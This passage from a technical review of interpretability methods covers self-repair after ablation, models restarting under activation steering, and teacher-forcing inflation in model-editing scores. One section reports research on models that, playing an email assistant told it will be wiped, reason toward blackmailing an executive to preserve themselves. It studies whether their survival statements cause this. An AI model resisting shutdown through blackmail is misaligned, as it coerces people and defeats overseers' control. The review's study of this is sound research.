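Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the verdict as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. A component that switched on only after a failure would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

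The scale also shows why the ablation method affects how much repair a researcher sees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, with a neutral value of 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it three units below neutral, whereas the false statement itself puts it only one unit below. The ablation has therefore replaced the signal for "true" with an unnaturally strong signal for "false". On the false statement, the same ablation strengthens the existing signal for "false". Setting the neuron to its average over a dataset comes closer to neutral but can still miss it on individual prompts.

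Gong and colleagues' findings fit this account better than the word "dormant" suggests. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation, and their response grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers. Ahmad and colleagues examined the same task in GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. A negative slope means only that a head's contribution rises as the signal falls, not that the head opposes the right answer in the intact model. Both accounts predict that freezing such heads would lower the logit difference after an ablation.

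The disagreement is about the mechanism and does not change the fixed-prefix score. Ahmad and colleagues also examined only one token after a yes-or-no style question, and chose components whose associated words were easy to recognise. They leave open whether the result extends to generative tasks.

### Restarts while the steering is still on

A model's correction over later tokens depends on what it has written. Earlier tests of self-recovery damaged the text and then had an unaltered model continue it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) instead kept the perturbation active at every token the model generated.

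McKenzie and colleagues steered five models with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many directions, often ones that respond to a recognisable topic. They asked the models 38 questions about how to do ordinary things, such as organise a closet or calculate a probability, and used features unrelated to the question. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart and scored each attempt's relevance out of 100. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each feature's strength until the model's first attempts averaged about 30.

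In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was answering a question about probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of these, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the rate of explicit recovery was 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2, all stayed below 1 per cent. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, which is strong evidence that steering led to the restarts. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6 per cent, so the effect doesn't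 depend on how the researchers found the direction.

The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison with and without steering, because the models differ in training as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the larger model at layer 33 because recoveries were easier to interpret there than at the layer on which the autoencoder was trained. They note that this choice could introduce bias.

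Recovery also depends on steering strength. In a separate test that used the same strength for every feature, the recovery rate peaked at 1.0 per cent at a strength just below the calibrated level, and fell at weaker and stronger settings. Weak steering leaves little to correct, while strong steering makes the text repetitive or incoherent. An average over all strengths would therefore be a poor measure of whether a model can recover.

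Asking the model to correct itself had a much larger effect than anything else tested. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but did not increase the share of restarts that improved the answer.

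### Ablating 26 features

To look for an internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues compared the features that were active when Llama-3.3-70B processed a question paired with its own answer and with an answer to a different question. They picked 26 features this way and set them to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, or from about 185 to about 137 responses. The first attempts scored about the same as before, so the drop was not due to smaller initial errors.

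As a control, they ablated three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26. The recovery rate was 4.2 per cent, slightly higher than without ablation, but the difference was within the margin of error. This makes it unlikely that ablating just any 26 similarly active features would reduce corrections.

About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text, so the set can't be called a detector of off-topic text. The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions, where they also separately ablated the 18 features that were on average more active on off-topic text and the 8 that were less active on it. Recoveries became less frequent when either group was ablated. But each condition had only about 240 responses, and the fall from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent with all 26 features ablated amounts to about three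 responses. In the main test, most recoveries still occurred with the features ablated, so the features are at most part of the cause.

### What triggers a restart

A restart under steering might mean that the model detects the disturbance in its activations, or only that it reads text that doesn't answer the question. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic responses, gave them to the same model with steering switched off, as if it had written them, and let it continue freely.

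The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 per cent of cases when given the first 500 characters of the off-topic text, and in 11.3 to 13.5 per cent when given 1,100 to 2,000 characters. About 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison with steering on throughout, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. This restart rate is lower than the 7.4 per cent in the main experiment because the comparison used only questions that had produced long off-topic text, which excludes responses with early corrections.

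Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even when the model has no access to the disturbance itself. In the terms of the refusal example in the second section, the steering vector has two opposing effects on restarts. The off-topic text it produces raises the restart rate from zero to between 7 and 13.5 per cent, while its direct effect on the model reading that text lowers the rate to 2 or 3 per cent. A researcher who saw only the steered model's restarts might mistake them for resistance to the steering, although the direct effect prevents more restarts than remain.

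A teacher-forced test on good answers would be unlikely to reveal either effect, as in the second section's example of leaving the topic. A test on the off-topic text could measure the suppression, for instance as a drop in the probability of "Wait" where the unsteered model might restart. In this comparison, the steering cut the chance of a restart by more than half.

The exact ratio is uncertain because the 7.0 per cent figure comes from 14 restarts in 200 trials, and because the researchers did not keep the steered counts for each prefix length.

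### Staying on topic after a restart

After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues to push it away. The new text may make this easier, since a model that has just written three sentences about probability is likely to write a fourth. McKenzie and colleagues tested how much of the later relevance this explains. For 447 recoveries, they scored steered text in three conditions, with a simpler judge whose scores aren't comparable to those above:

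| Text before the scored part | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from the unsteered model, as long as the text after the restart | 30.4 |
| The model's own failed attempt and restart | 54.5 |

The steering stayed on while the model wrote the scored text. An ordinary on-topic prefix raised the score by about 22 points, so recent text alone can counteract some of the steering. After a natural restart, the score was about 46 points higher than with no prefix. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the relevance after a correction.

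Several explanations have been proposed for the other half. The correction's wording may be a stronger cue than neutral on-topic text because it explicitly rejects the earlier topic. An internal mechanism may also activate when the model corrects itself, or the model may use the disturbance as information about what to avoid. The first explanation works entirely through the text, so the unexplained half is not a measure of internal resistance.

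Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers chose the cases. They defined a recovery as a restart after which the last attempt scored higher than the first. If the 447 cases all met this definition, the score of 54.5 is an average over successes only, while the score of 30.4 includes every continuation. Only about half of the restarts in the main experiment improved the answer, so including the failed ones would lower the 54.5 average, perhaps by a lot. A fairer test would give the text of each restart, successful or not, to a fresh steered run and score only what the model then wrote.

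### Recovery without a restart

All these rates count only explicit restarts. If a model returns to the question without saying so, the metric records a single attempt and does not count the recovery. The smaller models may recover this way more often than their restart rates would indicate, and the unsteered model may have done so in many of the cases where it did not restart.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with a second judge, which rated from 0 to 10 how far a response moved from off-topic to on-topic. A person then rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The person gave an average of only 3.3 to the responses that the judge had rated 8 or higher. Some of the responses that the judge mistook for recoveries were on topic from the start, and others were written entirely in another language. The researchers did not use these scores for any of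 their figures, so how often silent recovery happens remains unknown.

The metric can also overcount recovery, because any rise in score qualifies, including one from 10 to 15. The researchers also used a repetition penalty to prevent loops. It lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, so it may have helped the model move away from an off-topic theme it had already written about.

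### When deleted content comes back

Self-correction makes it harder to tell which parts of a text matter. If a researcher deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning and lets the model continue, the model may write the same idea again soon after. The outcome then stays the same, even though the idea may have been essential to it.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studies this in four models that write a chain of thought, which is reasoning before the answer. In the main scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe it that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They cut each one at every sentence, generated 100 new continuations from each cut, and sorted the resulting responses into six kinds, from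 acceptance to explicit blackmail.

Let $A$ be the outcome when sentence $S_i$ is present, and $A'$ the outcome when the model writes a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning in its place. The basic measure of importance is how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big]$$

By this measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. But the measure removes the content at only one position, so Macar and colleagues searched each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it was similar enough, they cut the text there and generated again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it took until its content no longer reappeared. They then recomputed importance using only continuations in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence appeared later.

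Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Completely removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that what the models wrote about survival did not lead them to choose blackmail, but note that the text may not reflect everything inside the network.

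The result for plans follows partly from the method. A continuation in which the model never writes anything like a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, so keeping only such continuations selects against blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is absent. This problem is smaller for self-preservation, where the selected continuations had almost the same outcomes as the rest.

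Deleting a sentence from a fixed text and scoring the remaining words has a related weakness. The later sentences stay in place, so the model cannot reintroduce the deleted idea, but those sentences may already repeat it or depend on it.

### Inserted sentences that the model ignores

Macar and colleagues also added sentences to the reasoning that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. For the on-policy sentences, the model wrote several candidates at the insertion point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context.

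Off-policy sentences changed the final rate of blackmail very little on average. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated it. A second scenario, in which the model might report misconduct, gave similar results. To see what happened immediately after each insertion, the researchers compared the 128 characters before it with the 128 after:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
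|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Same model, same context | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11 per cent of the on-policy ones. Plan shifts were almost as common after off-policy sentences (62 to 65 per cent) as after on-policy ones (67 per cent). Most off-policy sentences therefore changed the next line of reasoning, yet the final outcome changed little. The model may have returned to its earlier plan afterwards, or the shifts may have led in different directions and cancelled out. The local scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they end after 128 characters.

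On-policy sentences may also work better because they fit the text. In one example, the model had speculated that someone else might have the executive's passcode, and its own next sentence was "However, that's speculative." A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere and doesn't specify what is in doubt. Macar and colleagues also let an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities write insertions, but these were less effective than the model's own sentences, so a high probability for each word is evidently not enough.

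The advantage of on-policy sentences doesn't hold everywhere. On problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, the model ignored 32 per cent of on-policy sentences but only 9 per cent of handwritten ones, and the handwritten ones led to more plan shifts. This may be because a note of doubt about a calculation makes sense whoever wrote it.

Fixed text from another source can thus understate how much a change in the text matters. At least in scenarios like these, a researcher who wants to know whether an intervention works through a particular sentence should use a sentence the model wrote under that intervention.

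### Moving text from one prompt to another

Text can carry the influence of something that is no longer in the model's context. Macar and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts contained a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they selected one chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

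They then cut this reasoning after each sentence in turn and placed the part up to the cut under the same question without the hint. The model finished its reasoning and answered 100 times from each cut. This transplant resampling resembles activation patching, but it moves text between two runs instead of activations. The hint can influence the new answers only through the sentences already written, so the experiment measures a text-mediated effect.

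The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the unhinted model gave the hinted answer. This frequency usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly changes many decisions about which facts to recall or what to consider next, and each step is plausible enough that an unhinted model doesn't reject it.

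The rise alone is not evidence that the hint influenced the model. The researchers chose only reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and by the telescoping identity, the model's probability of giving that answer must rise from its usual rate to almost 100 per cent by the end of any such text. This would also happen in reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The spread of the increase over many sentences is more informative. A comparison with unhinted reasoning that made the same mistake would show whether this pattern is specific to hints.

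The word "Wait" also appeared 30 per cent less often across all the collected reasoning when the prompt contained a hint. Like steering, the hint both moved the text off course and made the model less likely to correct itself explicitly.

In another experiment, the researchers estimated what share of an effect passes through the text. Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite a job applicant to an interview, and the researchers changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning by meaning and used a regression to relate the name, the kinds of sentence and the decision. On average over eight CVs, the sentences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and a white man, and the result was statistically significant for five of the CVs. The researchers did not control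 which sentences the model wrote, so the 77.5 per cent also includes sentences that merely report a decision the model has already reached.

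## How much did teacher forcing inflate results in model editing?

Model editing changes a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question and otherwise behaves as before. Many papers score edits with teacher forcing and report success rates close to 100 per cent. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models under conditions closer to ordinary use and found an average success rate of 38.5 per cent. Teacher forcing was only one of four differences between the two tests, so it can't explain the whole gap.

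A common family of methods treats an MLP weight matrix $W$ as a store of facts. At the last token of the subject's name, the matrix receives a vector $k$ and turns it into a vector that influences the answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* describes these methods as variants of one problem, which is to find the change $U$ to the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\big\|(W+U)k_i-m_i\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\big\|Uk_j\big\|^2$$

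The first sum covers the facts to change, and $m_i$ is an output that would lead the model to the new answer. The second covers facts to preserve, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to its old behaviour on them.

Researchers usually report reliability (whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit), generalisation (whether it also gives that answer to reworded versions of the prompt) and locality (whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same).

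### One answer scored both ways

Yang and colleagues use questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", whose answer is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose that the name takes four tokens and that the edited model would begin its answer with "She".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Hor | acio | Cop | pola |
| Model's choice under teacher forcing | She | acio | Cop | pola |
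| Model's choice in free generation | She | was | married | to |

Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies "Hor" after the model has missed it, and the model then gets the other three tokens right. For a question $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the two scores are

$$A_{\text{forced}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v p(v\mid x,y_{<j})=y_j\Big]\qquad A_{\text{free}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_j=y_j\big]$$

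where $\hat y_j$ is the token that the model picks after its own earlier tokens. Here the forced score is 0.75 and the free score is 0. The free score may be too harsh, since the model might go on to name Coppola a few tokens later.

As the fourth section explained, greedy output matches a fixed text until the first token where the model's top choice differs from the text. Apart from ties and rounding, teacher forcing and greedy generation therefore agree on which answers are completely correct, so teacher forcing can raise the score only by giving partial credit for answers that the model gets wrong.

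### From 96 to 38.5 per cent

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 factual questions from the existing datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They tested each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly before editing. They made each edit separately, starting from the original model.

They compared six editing methods:

- FT-M trains the model further on the new answer.
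- ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer.
- MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers.
- MEND uses a second network to work out the weight change.
- GRACE leaves the original weights alone and stores corrections in a codebook.
- WISE keeps edited knowledge in a side memory and decides for each question whether to use it.

The 38.5 per cent is the average of all six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. In the usual editing test, the same edits averaged 97 per cent. Across all three models (the other two were Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b), the average fell from 95.6 to 38.9 per cent. MEND has no result for Llama-3-8b because it doesn't work with that architecture.

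The new questions account for little of the fall. Changing the test also lowered average reliability on two older benchmarks, from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact.

The usual test gives the model a bare question, supplies the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each token of the answer, stops at the length of the reference answer, and counts the tokens that match. The more realistic test adds a short instruction to answer the question. The model then continues from its own tokens until it produces a stop token, such as a full stop or a line break, and another language model judges whether the answer is correct.

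### Changing one condition at a time

To separate these differences, Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions from QAEdit. The judge was GPT-4o-mini.

| Prompt | Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Teacher-forced, token match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Bare question | Free, reference length, token match | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
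| Bare question | Free, reference length, judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Bare question | Free, model's own stop, judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| With instruction | Teacher-forced, token match | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| With instruction | Free, reference length, token match | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With instruction | Free, reference length, judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
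| With instruction | Free, model's own stop, judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

For each prompt, the first and second rows differ only in the source of the earlier tokens. With the instruction, this change lowers ROME from 0.930 to 0.851, WISE from 0.838 to 0.592 and GRACE from 0.412 to 0.036. Without the instruction, FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and GRACE drop by less than 0.04, and only WISE drops much, from 0.908 to 0.765.

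Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to errors that carry forward in free generation. The losses depend on the prompt because teacher forcing and free generation agree on completely correct answers. On the bare question, FT-M scores 1.000 under teacher forcing, so every token of every answer is right and free generation must also score 1.000. The instruction makes more edits fail, and teacher forcing can give those edits partial credit.

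GRACE is the extreme case. With the instruction, its teacher-forced score is 0.412, but the judge accepts only 0.3 per cent of its answers, even when they end at the reference length. Almost all of the teacher-forced score must be partial credit. The instruction alone lowered it from 0.998, a drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to GRACE's poor generalisation to new wording.

### When the model doesn't stop

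The largest drops on the bare question come from letting the model end its own answer. FT-M falls from 1.000 to 0.202. The first tokens of every answer are still correct, so the errors the judge finds are all in the text that follows.

In one example, the model names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then keeps repeating his name. In another, the model is asked when April Fools' Day ends and writes "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" instead of the correct answer, "April 1st". Cutting the answer at the reference length hides both problems, though only the second makes the answer wrong. We can't tell from these examples how serious the fall to 0.202 is, because they don't show how common each problem is.

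Reference-length truncation is separate from teacher forcing, since a researcher can also truncate freely generated text. But a teacher-forced test always stops at the end of the reference, because it has no later tokens to score. A partial remedy would be to add a stop token to the reference and check whether the model ranks it first. If the model also ranks the correct token first at every earlier position, then greedy decoding would produce the answer and stop.

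In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept that teacher forcing inflates editing scores. But they object to having a judge compare free-running output with the reference answer instead, arguing that the difference in length biases the judge. Most reference answers have fewer than five tokens, while evaluators often let the model write up to 512.

### How much of the fall is due to teacher forcing

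Averaged over the five methods in the table, the whole fall is 63 percentage points, from 97 to 34 per cent. How much of it comes from the supplied tokens depends on the order in which the conditions change:

| Change | Instruction added first | Instruction added last |
|---|---|---|
| Add the instruction | −17 points | +5 points |
| Stop supplying the correct tokens | −19 points | −4 points |
| Replace token matching with the judge | −7 points | −2 points |
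| Let the model decide when to stop | −20 points | −61 points |

Supplying the correct tokens thus accounts for 6 to 31 per cent of the fall. There is no single correct share because the parts interact, as the direct and text-mediated effects do in the second section. For instance, the instruction lowers the score when the answer ends at the reference length, but raises it on average when the model has to stop by itself.

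### Comparing with the unedited model

A high teacher-forced score after an edit is easier to interpret next to the score before it. Gu and colleagues tested three editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with questions from ZsRE:

| Model | Teacher-forced | Free, exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
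| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

Teacher forcing gives the highest score in every row, including the unedited model's. AlphaEdit's gain over the unedited model is 50 points under teacher forcing, 60 points by exact match and 50 points according to the judge. Teacher forcing therefore inflates AlphaEdit's score but inflates its gain little, if at all. For the other two methods, the gain under teacher forcing is about twice the gain according to the judge. All three measures rank the methods in the same order.

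Partial credit can also hide a successful edit. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested MEMIT on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, using questions from MQuAKE that require reasoning from an edited fact. After editing, the share of freely generated answers that contained the expected text rose from 0.050 to 0.153, but the teacher-forced score rose only from 0.204 to 0.211.

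In their other comparisons, the methods mostly ranked the same under both measures, with some reversals. Their third measure, the one normally used with CounterFact, is also scored on fixed text, by whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. MEMIT was the best of four methods on CounterFact in GPT-J by this measure, but third in free generation.

### Facts that should stay the same

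Locality scores have a similar problem. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* compares two measures of whether an edited model still gives the reference answer to an unrelated question. S-accuracy is the share of answers in which every reference token is the model's first choice at its position. It gives no partial credit, so by the argument above it is the same under teacher forcing and greedy generation. T-accuracy does give partial credit, because it is the share of individual tokens that are the model's first choice when the evaluator supplies the correct tokens before them.

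The researchers applied both measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before editing it. They first had it answer 2,000 ZsRE questions in its own words, and another model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference.

| Model's own response | Share of questions | S-accuracy | T-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reference | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| Disagrees with the reference | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |

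Neither measure shows whether the model can answer a question correctly. S-accuracy is close to zero even for questions it can answer, because its wording rarely matches the reference exactly. T-accuracy is almost as high for questions it gets wrong as for those it gets right. Given "Massachusetts" as the start of an answer, a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was.

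The experimenters then used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts at once and varied $\lambda$, the weight on preserving other facts, by a factor of 10,000. T-accuracy on unrelated questions stayed between 39.4 and 43.4 per cent, slightly above its value of 38.5 per cent before editing. Although T-accuracy showed no harm, the edited model's top prediction for the first token of the answer matched the original model's on only 43.6 per cent of the questions at the usual value of $\lambda$, and on 29.4 per cent at the lowest.

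The study instead recommends this comparison of opening tokens, along with the KL divergence at the same position. These measures respond clearly to $\lambda$ and need no reference answer, but they are still fixed-prefix scores, taken at a single position. The study acknowledges that its measures miss alternative valid continuations and dependencies later in the text.

### Free generation in later work

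Some developers of editing methods now report both teacher-forced and free-generation scores. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, propose GLIME, a method for making many edits one after another. On MQuAKE with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scores higher than GLIME on teacher-forced reliability (0.986 against 0.958) but lower in free generation (0.201 against 0.772). A researcher who saw only the teacher-forced scores would choose the method that works much less well in generated text.

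The fall from 0.986 to 0.201 can't be attributed to teacher forcing alone, because Jung and colleagues also changed the prompt format and the scoring rule. For free generation, they put the prompt into a question-and-answer format with the model's chat template, and they count an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in the first 16 tokens. AlphaEdit scored higher in free generation on reworded questions (0.389) than on the prompts used for the edits (0.201), which suggests that the prompt format matters. FT-L, one of the weakest methods, rose from 0.057 under teacher forcing to 0.140 in free generation, probably because the free-generation scoring rule is more lenient about where the answer appears.

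*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models on a different task, judging whether a statement is true. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT scores 98.0 per cent on the usual probability-based measure but 37.3 per cent on this task. The difference can't be attributed to decoding, because the model has to use the fact in a different way. Gu and colleagues likewise report that edited models that generate the new answer often don't select it when a multiple-choice question also offers the old one.

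Other papers have adopted Yang and colleagues' more realistic test. *EtCon* (2025) lets the edited model write until it produces its stop token and has a judge mark the complete answer correct or incorrect. *CrispEdit* (2026) makes 3,000 edits on each of three datasets and tests them in free generation, with and without a question-and-answer prompt.

Scoring free text by searching for the expected words can also produce errors. Pohl and colleagues describe an answer about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, for which the expected answer was "Rome". The response was counted as correct because it later mentioned Rome as his birthplace. They found that such false matches became more common once answers were longer than about 30 tokens.

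A judge that reads the whole answer can also detect when the model retracts an edited fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example from a two-step question. The model states the edited fact needed for the first step, then retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. The judge gives this response 0 out of 5 for factuality, whereas scoring only the first step would have counted the edit as a success.

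## Can one patch during generation decide the rest of the answer?

A patch, unlike an edit to the weights, can act at a single generation step. It can then affect the rest of the answer only by changing entries in the key-value cache or the next token the model picks. If that token stays the same, any later effect must come through the cache. A patch applied after the last layer doesn't change the cache directly, so it can affect the rest of the answer only by changing the token.

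### Through the next word alone

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied an intervention after the last layer. They found a direction $d$ in the output matrix that approximates how common each token is in ordinary text. The final vector $y$, which the output matrix turns into logits, splits into a part along $d$ and a remainder:

$$y=\lambda d+y_{\text{context}}$$

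A larger $\lambda$ favours common tokens. Liu and colleagues multiplied $\lambda$ by 0.65 at every token that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated. Its accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems rose from 87.7 to about 89.5 per cent, which is 14.3 per cent fewer errors. Changes of the same size in a random direction only lowered accuracy. In a repetition on nine models, each improved at its best setting, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. Picking the best of several settings tends to produce a gain even if the intervention does nothing.

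One problem is about sharing cookies at a birthday party. The unaltered model writes "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, leaves out the host and answers 18. The word "invited" had a probability of 16 per cent where the comma appeared. With the smaller $\lambda$, "invited" becomes the most likely continuation, and the model counts the host and correctly answers 15. A teacher-forced run along the original solution would show the changed prediction at the comma, but not that it changes the answer.

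The intervention can't have altered the cache directly, because it acts after the last layer. The comma is therefore a likely forking token, in the sense of the fourth section. But the intervention stayed on for the rest of the text and may have changed later choices too. Letting the unaltered model continue from "invited" would show whether that word is enough to decide the rest of the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", followed by either the right verb ("is") or the wrong one ("are"). Every model gave the correct number after the right verb. After the wrong verb, the smaller models still did, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog", but the 14B and 32B models were correct much less often. When "is" was the wrong verb, these larger models tended to write "1" whatever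 the correct number was. A single word could therefore override a calculation they were able to do. The larger models would rarely choose the wrong verb themselves, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in their own text.

### Through the cache

In the rhyming experiments in *Where's the Plan?*, a patch's effect has to begin through the other route, the cache. The paper patches either the last word of a couplet's first line or the newline after it, for instance to make the second line rhyme with "dread" instead of "doom". The prompts printed in the paper already contain the first few words of the second line, so a patch can't change the word that follows it.

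The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the experimenters patched all layers at one position, with 100 samples per condition from five pairs of prompts:

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
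| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the last word worked in Qwen3 models with about 4 billion parameters or more, and to some extent in the smallest Llama and Gemma models. Patching the newline worked only in Gemma-3-27B.

Patching one layer at a time explains the exception. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but most of that effect disappeared around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to have an effect, which peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. Attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline, and later tokens get it from there. Patching the last word above those layers doesn't change the information that has already been copied.

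Replacing the outputs of five of these heads at the newline redirected 46 per cent of the rhymes. Replacing only the top three had almost no effect, and replacing any single head had no measurable effect. Patching one head at a time and counting rhymes in the generated text would therefore not have identified any of the five.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could also predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. But patching that position left their rhymes almost unchanged, so these models evidently didn't depend on the information stored there.

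### Does the new text prepare for the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen also changed rhymes, but they asked whether the words before the rhyme change to suit it. A writer who plans to end a line on "night" has to lead up to it with words that fit, such as "in the". If a model plans in this way, part of a patch's effect should pass through the words between the patch and the rhyme.

They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that split an MLP's computation into many features, most inactive at any one time. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added another rhyme's features at 7 times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B Qwen3 models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

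They then took the original and the steered second lines, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete both lines with and without steering:

| | Original line | Steered line |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on: new rhyme | about the same as for the steered line | about the same as for the original line |
| Steering off: original rhyme | near 100% | near 60% |

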